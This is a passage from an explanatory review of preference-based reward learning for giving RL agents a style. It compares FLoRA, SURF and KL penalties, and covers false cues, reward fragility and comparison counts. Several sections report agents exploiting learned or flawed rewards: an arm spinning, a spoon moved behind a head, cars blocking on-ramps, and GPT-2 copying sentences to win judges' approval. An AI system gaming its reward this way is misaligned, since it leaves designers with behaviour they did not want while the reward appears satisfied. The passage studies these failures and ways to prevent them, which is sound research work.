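The matrix $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ maps those numbers to the layer's outputs. The constant α scales this addition. $B$ starts at zero, so the network's scores are initially unchanged. Training on the style comparisons then adjusts only $A$ and $B$, using the same cross-entropy loss as before.

Marta and colleagues used $r = 16$. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, while $A$ and $B$ together have 8,192, or one eighth as many. The addition depends on only 16 weighted sums of the layer's inputs, so it is less able to memorise a few clips. Removing it restores the original reward exactly. But freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the reward still favours doing the task, because a large addition can outweigh them.

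The researchers compared FLoRA with three alternatives. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. SURF also updates all the weights, but it adds training data by trimming clips and by labeling unjudged pairs with the network's own predictions when their confidence is very high. Co-training mixes the new comparisons with the original ones, which the engineer must have kept. In every case, the researchers trained a new policy from scratch on the updated reward, so poor results reflect forgetting in the reward, not in an existing policy.

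The table shows six of the 12 combinations of task and number of comparisons. Each cell gives the task return, then the style return, averaged over five runs. Higher is better for both, and zero is the best possible style return in the arm tasks.

| Task, number of comparisons | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer, 200 | 3,576 / −94 | 3,506 / −126 | 2,432 / −29 | 2,971 / −18 |
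| Close a drawer, 400 | 4,622 / −3.9 | 4,203 / −1.0 | 3,663 / −3.0 | 3,412 / −10.7 |
| Press a button, 200 | 1,044 / −13 | 738 / −21 | 1,035 / −4.9 | 210 / −22 |
| Press a button behind a wall, 400 | 1,645 / −13.4 | 1,585 / −8.7 | 1,392 / −6.1 | 727 / −4.9 |
| Walk on two legs, 50 | 482 / 633 | 577 / 775 | 561 / 826 | 328 / 722 |
| Walk on two legs, 100 | 686 / 917 | 632 / 856 | 622 / 916 | 333 / 864 |

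FLoRA had a higher task return than full fine-tuning in all 12 combinations, though some gaps were smaller than the spread between runs. But it scored worse than full fine-tuning on style in four combinations, including the drawer with 200 comparisons. It had the best style return of the four methods in only two combinations, while SURF and co-training each had the best in four.

A high style return can also be misleading, because a method that forgets the task can still earn one. In the arm tasks, the style reward subtracts points while the arm is on the left, so an arm that waits on the right and never touches the drawer loses no points.

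The engineer can partly control this trade-off by changing α, the strength of the addition. On a simulated running robot, a higher α lowered the task return and raised the style return. FLoRA and SURF together had a higher task return than SURF alone in all 12 combinations and a higher style return in 11.

A program answered the comparisons by ranking clips on the sum of the task and style rewards, with an error rate of about 10%, so even the new comparisons contained some information about the task. A designer who judged only the style would provide less of this information, and the learned reward might then become less accurate about the task.

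Marta and colleagues also tested the method on two real robots, again with a program answering the preference questions. They say that answering the questions themselves made no difference, but give no figures. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, had to follow a person while staying on one particular side. The policies were trained in simulation with 100 comparisons, and each then ran on the real robot for 20 episodes. An episode succeeded if Spot came within half a metre of its goal position. A near-collision means Spot's built-in collision avoidance had to take over.

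| Following a person | FLoRA | SURF | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 65 | 75 | 10 |
| Near-collisions (%) | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Average final distance from the goal (m) | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.61 |

SURF succeeded in two more episodes out of 20 than FLoRA, but it had four times as many near-collisions. Full fine-tuning succeeded in 10% of episodes, and its average final distance from the goal was 0.61 metres. Its 18 failures must therefore have ended between 0.62 and 0.68 metres away on average, just outside the limit for success, while SURF's five failures must have ended at least 3 metres away on average. With a slightly wider limit, full fine-tuning might have had a much higher success rate.

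The other robot, a real arm, had to close a drawer slowly. Over six episodes, it pushed the drawer an average of 2.58 centimetres with FLoRA, 1.40 with SURF and 0.05 with full fine-tuning. The arm also moved slowest with FLoRA, as intended. No method closed the drawer completely, because the real spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

### Penalising departures from the base policy

When the policy is the only record of the task, an engineer can protect it by penalising changes to its behaviour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought this idea to learning from human comparisons, crediting the penalty to earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. For an agent that chooses actions, their modified reward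 becomes

$$R(s,a) = r_{\text{style}}(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\rho(a \mid s)}$$

Here π is the policy being trained, ρ is the frozen base policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (This β is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) The average of the logarithm over actions sampled from π is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical.

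Suppose the base agent follows the wall 95% of the time at a junction and takes the central path 5% of the time. After some fine-tuning, it takes each route half the time. Choosing the central path now incurs a penalty of β × log(0.5/0.05) = 2.30β, while following the wall earns a bonus of 0.64β because the agent does so less often than before. The average penalty is 0.83β per visit to the junction, and the style reward has to outweigh it.

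According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy varied and keeps the agent close to behaviour that the reward network can score reliably. In their style experiments, it also took the place of a task reward. People judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and relevant. After training on 5,000 judgements, each a choice among four continuations, people preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness.

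Like the weight in the previous section, β is hard to choose directly. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at different distances from the base model, so the researchers adjusted β automatically until the divergence reached a set value. The user then specifies how far the policy may depart from the base model, much as a designer using Microsoft's scheduler specifies how much task reward the agent may lose. However, the divergence doesn't measure whether the agent still does its job. An odd but harmless gesture can add as much to the divergence as a fatal mistake if the base agent was equally unlikely to do either.

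Chen and colleagues applied the penalty to robots controlled by diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of actions in many small steps. The exact divergence between two such policies is hard to compute, so the researchers added up the divergences of the individual steps, which gives an upper limit on it. Their printed formula adds the penalty to the reward instead of subtracting it, but this is presumably a misprint, since their results are consistent with subtraction.

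In the first task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and the preference was to keep the pusher out of one corner. In the other two, an arm stacks one block on another, and the preference was to line up the blocks' centres in one task and their edges in the other. Each reward network learned from 1,024 pairs of single states. A person labelled the pairs for the pushing task.

| Preference | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Change in style |
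|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pusher out of a corner | 98 | 90 | See below |
| Line up the blocks' centres | 88 | 92 | Final offset fell from 3.91 to 0.94 cm |
| Line up the blocks' edges | 88 | 96 | Final angle fell from 33.0° to 21.2° |

For the corner, Chen and colleagues report that the share of runs entering the forbidden area rose from 0% to 100%. But they conclude that the robot learned to avoid the area, so the figure is probably the share that stayed out. The detour roughly doubled the length of a run, from 58 steps to 120. Success improved in the stacking tasks because well-aligned blocks also make a more stable stack. The style conflicts with the task only in the pushing task, where the robot's success rate fell by eight percentage points.

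Chen and colleagues then repeated the pushing experiment with penalty weights from 0.5 down to 0. At high weights, the robot behaved almost as before and did not follow the preference. At low weights, it followed the preference but became much worse at pushing the block. The effect on stacking was less regular.

### When the penalty blocks the style

Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best policy under the penalty, which shows why a high weight can suppress a style altogether:

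$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y) \propto \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the paper, $y$ is a piece of text, but it can also be a route in an environment without randomness. Each route's new probability is its probability under the base policy multiplied by a factor that grows with the route's reward, so a route the base policy never takes stays at zero probability whatever its reward.

The three routes from the previous section show how much the base policy matters. Their total style scores were 2.0 for following the wall (A), 9.6 for taking the central path (B) and 100 for wandering in the open (C). Suppose the agent trains on style alone, and the base agent takes A in 95% of runs and B in nearly all the others. Wandering requires 100 unusual steps, so if the base agent takes each with probability 0.1, the probability of C is $10^{-100}$.

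With these numbers, B is the most likely route for any β between 0.40 and 2.58. The agent stays at the wall if β is higher and wanders if it is lower. The penalty can replace the task reward here because the base agent almost never fails this way.

If the base agent takes B only once in 10,000 runs, the range shrinks to between 0.41 and 0.83. At one run in a billion, no value of β makes B the most likely route, and the agent switches directly from following the wall to wandering as the penalty weakens. A KL penalty therefore suits styles that the base agent already shows occasionally. For other styles, the designer needs a base agent with more varied behaviour, a task reward that rules out wandering, or several rounds of training in which each improved policy becomes the new base.

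### False cues

A reward network can fit the designer's answers and still learn to reward the wrong thing. Suppose the designer wants the agent to stay far from walls, but every judged clip comes from a room whose walls are to the south. The network could then fit the answers by rewarding the agent for being far to the north. In a room with a wall to the north, that reward would send the agent into the wall. *Acting with Style* used a single navigation task, so its results can't rule out this mistake.

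*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of such mistakes. The researchers trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons per task, all labelled correctly by a program, and then trained agents on the learned rewards. The table compares these agents with agents trained on the true reward. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons from the same kind of data that the network predicted correctly.

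| Simulated task | Network's accuracy (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the tip of an arm to a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In the first task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave a small bonus for speed, and the agent exploited it by moving far faster than in any judged clip. The failing agents scored higher than the competent ones on the learned rewards, so they had maximised those rewards successfully, and poor training was not the cause.

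The feeding robot's learned reward picked up a false cue from a relevant measurement, the spoon's position. Nearly all the training clips showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. If the mouth is at position 0 and positions in front of it are negative, the correct score falls with the spoon's distance from 0. A network that rewards higher positions also ranks −5 above −20, so it fits these clips equally well. But at +15, behind the mouth, the correct score is lower than at 0, while the learned score is higher. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

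More comparisons of the same kind gave limited help. Going from 780 to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success rate from 5.7% to 60.3%, but the scratching robot's only from 0% to 1.3%. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint angles, from the reward network's input greatly improved the performance of an arm that had to reach a target. But when the feeding robot's reward network had no information about the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A designer who watches video may likewise react to an animation or a sound that is missing from the reward network's input.

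The reward networks' accuracy on new comparisons was a poor predictor of how good the agents would be. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse agents than others with 98.5%. Occasional errors in the preference answers also made the agents much worse, even though accuracy stayed high.

The policy can pick up a false cue even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent may learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. A character that learned its style on one map could fail on another because the learned reward is wrong or because the policy picked up a false cue.

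### Rewards that work for only one agent

A studio may want to reuse a style reward for a second character, but learned rewards often fail to train a new agent well. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained an agent and a reward network together, froze the reward, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. On a simulated running robot, they also varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training between rounds improved the first agent but made the new agents worse.

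The likely reason is the choice of clips. With 8 million training steps in total, nearly all the judged clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they also included poor and middling attempts. A new agent starts out clumsy, so a network trained almost entirely on good running gives it little useful guidance. The effect depends on the environment, though, since longer training did not significantly increase failures in small environments where the researchers could list every state.

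Fine-tuning for style produces the same kind of data that caused trouble here, because every clip comes from a competent base agent. This does little harm to that agent, which rarely needs guidance on clumsy behaviour, but the learned reward may give misleading scores to a new agent starting from random weights. A studio reusing a style reward should therefore apply it to a second competent agent that moves in a similar way, and keep a task reward alongside it.

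### Which precautions help?

Collecting new comparisons as the agent trains is the most direct remedy, because the designer can reject a trick as soon as the agent starts using it. Atari agents did poorly when people gave feedback only early in training, which supports this approach, but it doesn't always work. Tien and colleagues added comparisons of their agent's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, and the learned reward still favoured the wrong behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues found that continuous feedback improved their model's summaries but made almost no difference to the two writing styles. The penalty probably kept the styled text close to the samples that people had already judged.

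Choosing new pairs that are likely to expose the reward's mistakes may help. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a flawed hand-written reward, such as a traffic reward for high average speed, which cars can exploit by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. Its method, PBRR, keeps this reward and trains a network to add a correction. Each comparison pairs a run of the current agent with a run of a trusted reference policy, so exploitation appears next to ordinary behaviour.

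If the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly, PBRR discourages the network from correcting either run's score. If the ranking is wrong, PBRR discourages changes to the preferred run's score, so the network mainly lowers the score of the rejected run. On a set of tasks known for reward exploitation, PBRR matched or beat all the other methods with far fewer comparisons, though a program supplied the preferences. For teaching style, the base agent is an obvious reference. Lowering scores suits a style based on avoiding something, such as contact with walls, better than one that adds a flourish.

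New comparisons can't correct the judge's shortcuts. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, it copied whole sentences, and judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. Some judges seem to have relied on checking for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Similarly, a designer who always picks the slower clip as the stealthier one could teach a character only to move slowly.

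Averaging several reward networks reduces a different kind of error. In a small two-room environment, McKinney and colleagues trained new agents on rewards from either one network or the average of five. With one network, some new agents did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With five, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. A single network sometimes gave a very high score to an unfamiliar state by chance, and averaging lowered these scores. But averaging won't remove a false cue that appears in all the clips, because all five networks will learn it.

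Penalising unfamiliar states directly has worked less well. Tien and colleagues trained another network to recognise states unlike those in the judged clips, and used its output to penalise the agent. No penalty strength they tried helped, and performance got even worse because the agent could now exploit the second network too. Ziegler and colleagues' penalty avoids this weakness because it is calculated from the actual probabilities of two policies instead of a learned estimate.

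Stopping the agent's training early limits over-optimisation, in which further training raises the learned reward while the behaviour gets worse. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. When Ziegler and colleagues let their language model move further from the original model, it earned more reward but wrote less natural text. Early stopping limits this distance, as a KL penalty does. Testing the agent regularly, as de Heuvel and colleagues did, shows which version to keep. Stopping the reward network's training early is not a substitute for stopping the agent's. Tien and colleagues stopped training their reward network once the loss on held-out data had not fallen for ten passes through the comparisons, but it still learned false cues.

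The engineer therefore has to measure task performance separately, from the fine-tuned agent's behaviour. Tien and colleagues found that a reward learned from error-prone answers was closer to the true reward on the judged clips than one learned from perfect answers. On the states that the trained agents visited, the reward learned from perfect answers was closer. One measure of success may not be enough either, as SURF's near-collisions with Spot show.

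The designer can also choose a few clips that clearly show the intended style and compare their scores under the learned reward with the fine-tuned agent's. If the agent scores higher but looks worse, it is exploiting the reward. Moving the walls and the goal before this test would also show whether the network had learned to reward "north".

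## How many comparisons are needed?

In the navigation experiment, 50 comparisons were enough. Microsoft Research counted training as successful only if the agent completed the task, kept a high enough mean distance from the nearest wall, and earned an acceptable task reward, which roughly reflected how long it took to reach the goal.

The figure of 50 comparisons is hard to generalise. Microsoft Research describes the training as reliable but does not report how many runs it made, how much they varied, or where it set the two thresholds. It also does not report who answered the comparisons, which may have been a researcher watching the clips or a program comparing wall distances. Without results for other numbers of comparisons, we cannot tell whether 30 would have worked too. The researchers expected more complex environments and styles to need more comparisons.

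### Counts from other studies

Christiano and colleagues taught agents three behaviours that had no reward function, making the comparisons themselves. A backflip took 900 comparisons. A two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800. In the driving game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them. It did this for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted the behaviour.

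Later researchers tried to reduce these numbers. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, trained the reward network on extra pairs that nobody had judged. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, first trained it on other tasks. The table compares their counts with those from earlier sections.

| Work | What the agent learned | Starting point | Who answered | Comparisons | Result |
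|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research | Central path around two walls | Competent agent | Not reported | 50 | Reached the wanted behaviour |
| de Heuvel and colleagues | Keeping away from a person | Competent agent | Program | 15 and 60 | Closest distance rose from 1.2 m to between 2.1 and 3.2 m |
| Chen and colleagues | Pushing a block while avoiding a corner | Competent agent | Person | 1,024 | Avoided the corner; task success fell from 98% to 90% |
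| Christiano and colleagues | Running on one leg | Untrained agent | Researchers | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflips | Untrained agent | Researchers | 900 | Landed upright and repeated |
| Christiano and colleagues | Driving level with traffic | Untrained agent | Researchers | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the episode |
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight standard robot tasks | Untrained agent | Researchers and paid judges | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
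| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | Untrained agent | Paid judges | 5,500 per game | Learned substantially in most games |
| Park and colleagues | Opening a window with a robot arm | Untrained agent | Program | 400 | Matched training on the true reward |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Six robot-arm tasks | Untrained agent, pre-trained reward network | Program | 200 to 2,500 | Near-perfect success on almost all tasks |
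| Hejna and Sadigh | Four simpler tasks | Untrained agent, pre-trained reward network | Mainly one expert | 36 to 100 | Learned to close a window, which PEBBLE failed to do |
| Marta and colleagues | Styles for simulated and real robots | Untrained agent, pre-trained reward network | Program | 20 to 400 | Task and style results varied by method |

The two smallest counts for a competent agent, 15 and 50, fit the idea that adding a style takes fewer comparisons than teaching a behaviour from scratch. But both styles involve keeping a distance from something, and both agents only had to steer across a flat surface. A backflip requires coordinated joints, so the gap between 50 comparisons and the backflip's 900 reflects the difficulty of the behaviour as well as the starting point. Chen and colleagues also started with a competent agent, yet used more than 1,000 comparisons.

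The counts for pre-trained reward networks leave out the comparisons used in pre-training. Marta and colleagues taught a style with 20 to 400 comparisons, but their networks had already learned from 500 for the walking and running robots and from 5,000 or 20,000 for the robot-arm tasks.

Human answers can also be less useful than synthetic ones, which a program generates. On the standard robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, with one exception where human answers did better. On Atari, 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. A designer who replaces the program may therefore need up to twice as many comparisons, and perhaps more if the clips are hard to tell apart.

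### How much of a person's time this takes

The paid judges in 2017 averaged three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, 50 comparisons take about three or four minutes, 900 take 45 to 75 minutes, and 1,300 take 65 to 108 minutes. The researchers made the backflip's 900 comparisons in less than an hour, so they must have averaged under four seconds each. Judging time across all their experiments with human judges ranged from 30 minutes to five hours.

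Park and colleagues write that 100 or 1,000 comparisons take only a few minutes. This is right for 100, which would take five to eight minutes, but 1,000 would take around an hour.

Waiting for the agent to train adds to these times. Hejna and Sadigh had one expert train four policies at once on the same computer. On the simplest task, each policy needed 36 answers, and the expert finished all 144 in about 22 minutes. On the task with the most comparisons, 400 answers took about an hour, or roughly nine seconds each, including the waiting and the pairs the expert skipped. Fifty comparisons would take about eight minutes at this pace.

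Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing human effort further would bring diminishing returns. For a style that needs only 50 comparisons, halving the number would save a designer a couple of minutes. The reduction matters more when a style needs thousands of comparisons or a designer wants to try dozens of styles.

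### How much information an answer carries

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* that a pairwise comparison contains at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. This limit sets a minimum number of comparisons for learning any style.

Suppose a designer wants the agent to keep one particular distance from the wall, out of 64 possible distances numbered from 1 to 64, and always prefers the clip that comes closer to that distance. The software first shows a clip at distance 32 beside one at distance 33, and the designer's answer rules out half of the distances. The next pair comes from the middle of the remaining 32, and the answer again rules out half. After six answers only one distance is left, because $2^6 = 64$. Five answers could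 not guarantee this, since they have only 32 possible combinations.

Mistakes reduce the information in each answer. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, an answer carries at most

$$1 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Identifying the distance takes six bits. At 0.53 bits per answer, the designer needs about 12 answers (6/0.53 = 11.3). If 25% of the answers are wrong, each carries only 0.19 bits and the minimum rises to 32.

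These minimums assume the best possible choice of questions and use of the answers. A simpler method is to ask each of the six questions five times and take the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, this method finds the right distance 95% of the time, but it takes 30 answers.

The limit of one bit applies when an answer has only two possible values. Microsoft's prototype also has an "even" button, so an answer could carry up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits if all three buttons were equally likely. In practice most answers carry less, because they are partly predictable. If earlier answers make one of two choices 90% likely, the new answer carries less than half a bit on average.

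### Why a reward network needs more than the minimum

The example assumes that the style is known to be a distance from the wall, so the answers only have to identify which distance. A reward network starts without this information. Suppose its input consists of ten measurements, including speed, turning rate, distance to the goal and distance to the wall. If the style depends on only one of them, identifying it adds $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits, which raises the minimum to 18 answers when 10% of answers are wrong. If each of the ten measurements has its own preferred value out of 64, the total is 60 bits, or 113 answers.

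A neural network can represent far more reward functions than these. With ten inputs and two layers of 64 units, it has 4,929 adjustable weights. Many settings of the weights fit 50 answers equally well, but they can give very different scores to behaviour that nobody has judged.

Unlike in the example, the software cannot request a clip at exactly distance 32, because it has to use whatever the agent did. Two clips usually differ in several ways, so if the designer prefers the clip where the agent is slower and further from the wall, the answer does not show which difference mattered. Many pairs also repeat a question that earlier answers have settled. As the agent changes, it reaches places where even a well-trained network needs new answers.

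Recent theory connects the number of comparisons needed with the quality of the starting point. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study a learner that starts with old comparisons and then collects new ones. The learner keeps probability distributions over possible reward functions and over how the environment might respond to its actions. In each round it draws two guesses from these distributions, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies, and asks a judge which run is better. It then updates the distributions.

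After $K$ new comparisons, the final policy's expected return falls short of the best possible one by an amount that Agnihotri and colleagues call simple regret. They prove that, with probability at least $1 - 3\delta_1$, it is no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{10\,\delta_2 S^2 A H^3 \ln\frac{2KSA}{\delta_1} + 3SAH^2\varepsilon^2}{2K(1 + L) - L}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{SAH}{\delta_1}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in a run. The policy that the learner could compute from the old comparisons alone comes within ε of the best return, except with a probability of at most $\delta_2$. A better starting policy makes both terms in the numerator smaller. Since the denominator grows with the square root of $K$, halving the bound takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

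The formula supports Microsoft's reasons for starting from a competent agent, but it cannot predict how many comparisons are needed. For example, a small grid might have 100 states, four actions and runs of 20 steps, with each step earning between 0 and 1 point. If the starting policy is within one point of the best return with 90% probability, then 50 comparisons and $\delta_1 = 0.05$ give a bound of about 1,800 points on the shortfall from the best return, although no policy can fall short by more than 20. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and a known list of features on which the reward depends. Designers rarely have such a list for a style that is hard to describe.

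The results suggest that knowing how competent the earlier judge was helps. The learner did substantially better when it also had an estimate of this competence, because it could then give the judge's answers the right amount of weight.

### A competent start and fewer measurements

Starting with a trained agent probably reduces the number of comparisons needed, because the judge's answers have to convey only the style. To measure the reduction, researchers would have to teach the same style to a trained agent and an untrained one, using the same judge and the same test of success.

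Using fewer features to describe the agent's behavior can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues needed only a couple of dozen rankings on small problems where the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. With ten such features, the software has to find ten weights instead of thousands. But a small number of comparisons can still take a lot of work if each one is slow to judge. Christiano and colleagues gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as that line of work but used less than ten times as much human time, because their judges watched short clips instead of whole runs.

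As with the feeding robot, a short list of features must include everything that matters. For a wall-avoiding agent, the distance to the nearest wall, the speed and the turning rate may be enough, but for a menacing character, nobody may know which measurements to keep.

Choosing pairs by disagreement had mixed results here too. Hejna and Sadigh found that it helped considerably when a robot arm learned to open a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks. When people answered, many of these pairs looked identical to them, so the researchers added a skip button and drew half of the pairs at random on the two robot-arm tasks.

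### Using clips that nobody has judged

An agent in training produces far more clips than a person can judge. SURF, a method by Park and colleagues, uses some of the unjudged clips. It draws a pair of them and uses the reward network to predict which one the person would prefer. If the predicted probability is above a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, SURF treats the prediction as a real answer. Otherwise, it discards the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.99 means that one clip's total score is about 4.6 higher than the other's.

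Like Hu and colleagues' method, SURF shortens the clips in a pair and keeps the original answer. It trims both to the same random length, because otherwise the longer clip could have a higher total reward just by containing more steps.

With 400 comparisons, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward at opening a window with a robot arm. PEBBLE, the method SURF builds on, had needed 2,500 in an earlier study. When Park and colleagues tested between 50 and 400 comparisons on a walking robot, SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest at 50 and 100. With 100 comparisons, SURF's two parts, predicted answers and trimming, each improved the walking robot's performance, and using both worked best.

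The predicted answers contain no new information about what the person wants. They train the network to apply what it has learned more consistently, which helps if it has learned the right thing. But if the network has learned "away from the wall" instead of "north", it will confidently label more pairs the same way. The walking robot did worse when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.95. All these results used synthetic labels from a program that never made a mistake. A designer's errors could spread to the unjudged pairs, so the method may save fewer comparisons with real people.

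### Pre-training the reward network on other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh looked for savings in comparisons from earlier tasks. They used a method called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights that adapt quickly. If ψ stands for the network's weights and $D_i$ for the comparisons from earlier task $i$, each round of pre-training changes the weights by

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta_2 \nabla_\psi \sum_i \text{loss}\big(\psi - \eta_1 \nabla_\psi \text{loss}(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

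The inner part takes one training step on the comparisons from a single task. The outer part measures the loss after that step and adjusts the starting weights to reduce it. The step sizes are $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Unlike ordinary pre-training, which fits the weights to the old answers directly, MAML optimizes them to predict those answers well after a little more training.

When a new task begins, the software adapts these weights to the person's first answers. After each later batch, it returns to the pre-trained weights and adapts them again to all the answers collected so far. Restarting matters because the agent's behaviour and the set of answers keep changing. A version that continued training from its latest weights did worse.

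The researchers pre-trained the network on ten robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door, with 25 variations of each task and 6,000 synthetic comparisons per variation. They then tested it on six other tasks with a twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE had used. In five of the six, the agent ended up as good as one trained on the true reward. Halving the number of comparisons made little difference on three of them.

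A test with a running robot is closer to teaching a style. The network had learned from ten running speeds and had to adapt to an eleventh, 1.5 metres per second. It needed about 100 comparisons to adapt, while PEBBLE was still far behind after 1,000.

| Method and task | Comparisons without the method | Comparisons with it | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF, opening a window | 2,500 | 400 | Program |
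| Pre-trained network, hardest robot-arm task | 50,000 | 2,500 | Program |
| Pre-trained network, running at a new speed | More than 1,000 | About 100 | Program |

These lower counts exclude the comparisons used in pre-training. The ten robot-arm tasks supplied 1.5 million comparisons, and the ten running speeds supplied 400,000. A program could answer them all because the earlier tasks had known reward functions. Having people answer 1.5 million comparisons would be impractical, since it would take nearly 1,700 hours at four seconds each.

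A studio has no reward functions for styles such as stealth or menace, but Hejna and Sadigh suggest another source of comparisons, which they did not test. If a policy for an earlier task exists, the software can assume that it performs that task better than other policies do. A studio that had already trained a creeping guard and a charging warrior could therefore label the guard's clips as stealthier without asking anybody. This would require several finished styles, so it would not help with the first few.

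Pre-training can also hinder learning. The researchers expect it to do worse than starting from scratch if the new task differs greatly from the old ones. They also report that it sometimes kept the reward network too close to what it had learned before. For example, a network pre-trained on ten cautious walks might need many answers before it scored a swagger highly.

The evidence with human answers is encouraging but limited. With 64 answers per policy, a robot arm learned to close a window using the pre-trained network, while PEBBLE failed completely. A single expert who knew the method and the tasks gave all these answers, and each method had only two runs. On a simpler arm task, four people each trained one agent per method, using 48 answers per agent, and the pre-trained network did better for all four. These tests compared the methods at the same number of answers, so they do not show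 how many answers pre-training saves.

Performance stayed fairly steady as long as at least 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward, and got worse below that. On the robot-arm tasks, the expert skipped fewer pairs and made fewer mistakes when the reward network was pre-trained. Pre-training led the arm to move towards the objects early on, so the clips showed clearer differences, such as a closed window beside an open one.

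### Deciding when to stop

Most of these researchers fixed the number of comparisons in advance and measured success with a known reward. A designer who has no formula for the style can instead judge success from the reward network's predictions, the agent's task performance and a blind comparison of the old and new agents.

The reward network should predict answers that it has not trained on. Holding out about 37% of the answers, as Christiano and colleagues did for each network, leaves only 18 test answers out of 50. If the network predicts 80% of them correctly, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere between about 60% and 95%. Testing the network on each new batch before training on it makes better use of the answers, because every answer is used for both testing and training. The test also always covers the agent's latest behaviour. The test pairs should be chosen at random, because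 pairs chosen for disagreement between the networks are harder to predict.

The designer's own consistency limits how high this agreement can go. The software can estimate that consistency by showing some pairs again later with the sides swapped. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the designer will give the same answer twice in 82% of cases, and even a perfect reward network will predict only 90% of the answers. If agreement stays near this limit for two or three batches, more comparisons of the same kind will probably add little. The agent may still behave badly, since networks that predicted more than 90% of answers correctly have produced agents that failed.

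Task performance needs its own test, with training switched off and varied starting positions, walls and goals. Ruling out rare failures takes many runs. If an agent reaches its goal in 20 out of 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. After 100 successes in 100 runs, it could still be as high as 3%.

For the blind comparison, the software records the old and new agents from the same starting positions and shows each pair in random order without labels. The judge picks the clip that better fits the style. If there were no difference, the new agent would win 15 or more out of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time, so 15 wins is good evidence of an improvement. But this test can easily miss a small improvement. A new agent that the judge would pick in 60% of all possible pairs has only a 13% chance of winning 15 or more out of 20.

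This test should first compare the new agent with the base agent, to check that the style is visible at all. Later tests should compare it with the agent from the previous round, to check whether the latest training comparisons made a difference. Someone who did not answer the training comparisons should judge at least some of the pairs, because the designer may recognise the new agent from its habits and may also have taught it a shortcut that a colleague would not accept as stealth or menace.

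| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Predictions are poor but improving | Answer another batch |
| Predictions stay poor, and the designer's repeated answers differ | Agree on a clearer idea of the style, or show clips that differ more |
| Predictions are good, but the agent looks the same as before | Train the agent for longer or raise the style weight |
| Predictions are good, but the agent looks worse | Compare clips of the new behaviour with older ones |
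| The agent fails its task too often | Lower the style weight before asking for more answers |
| The style is visible, the task is safe, and the latest version no longer beats the previous one | Stop |

Twenty blind pairs and ten repeated ones add 30 judgements to 50 training comparisons, but they take only two or three minutes. The designer can run the blind test only on versions that have passed the task test, since a character that cannot reach its goal needs more training no matter how well it moves.

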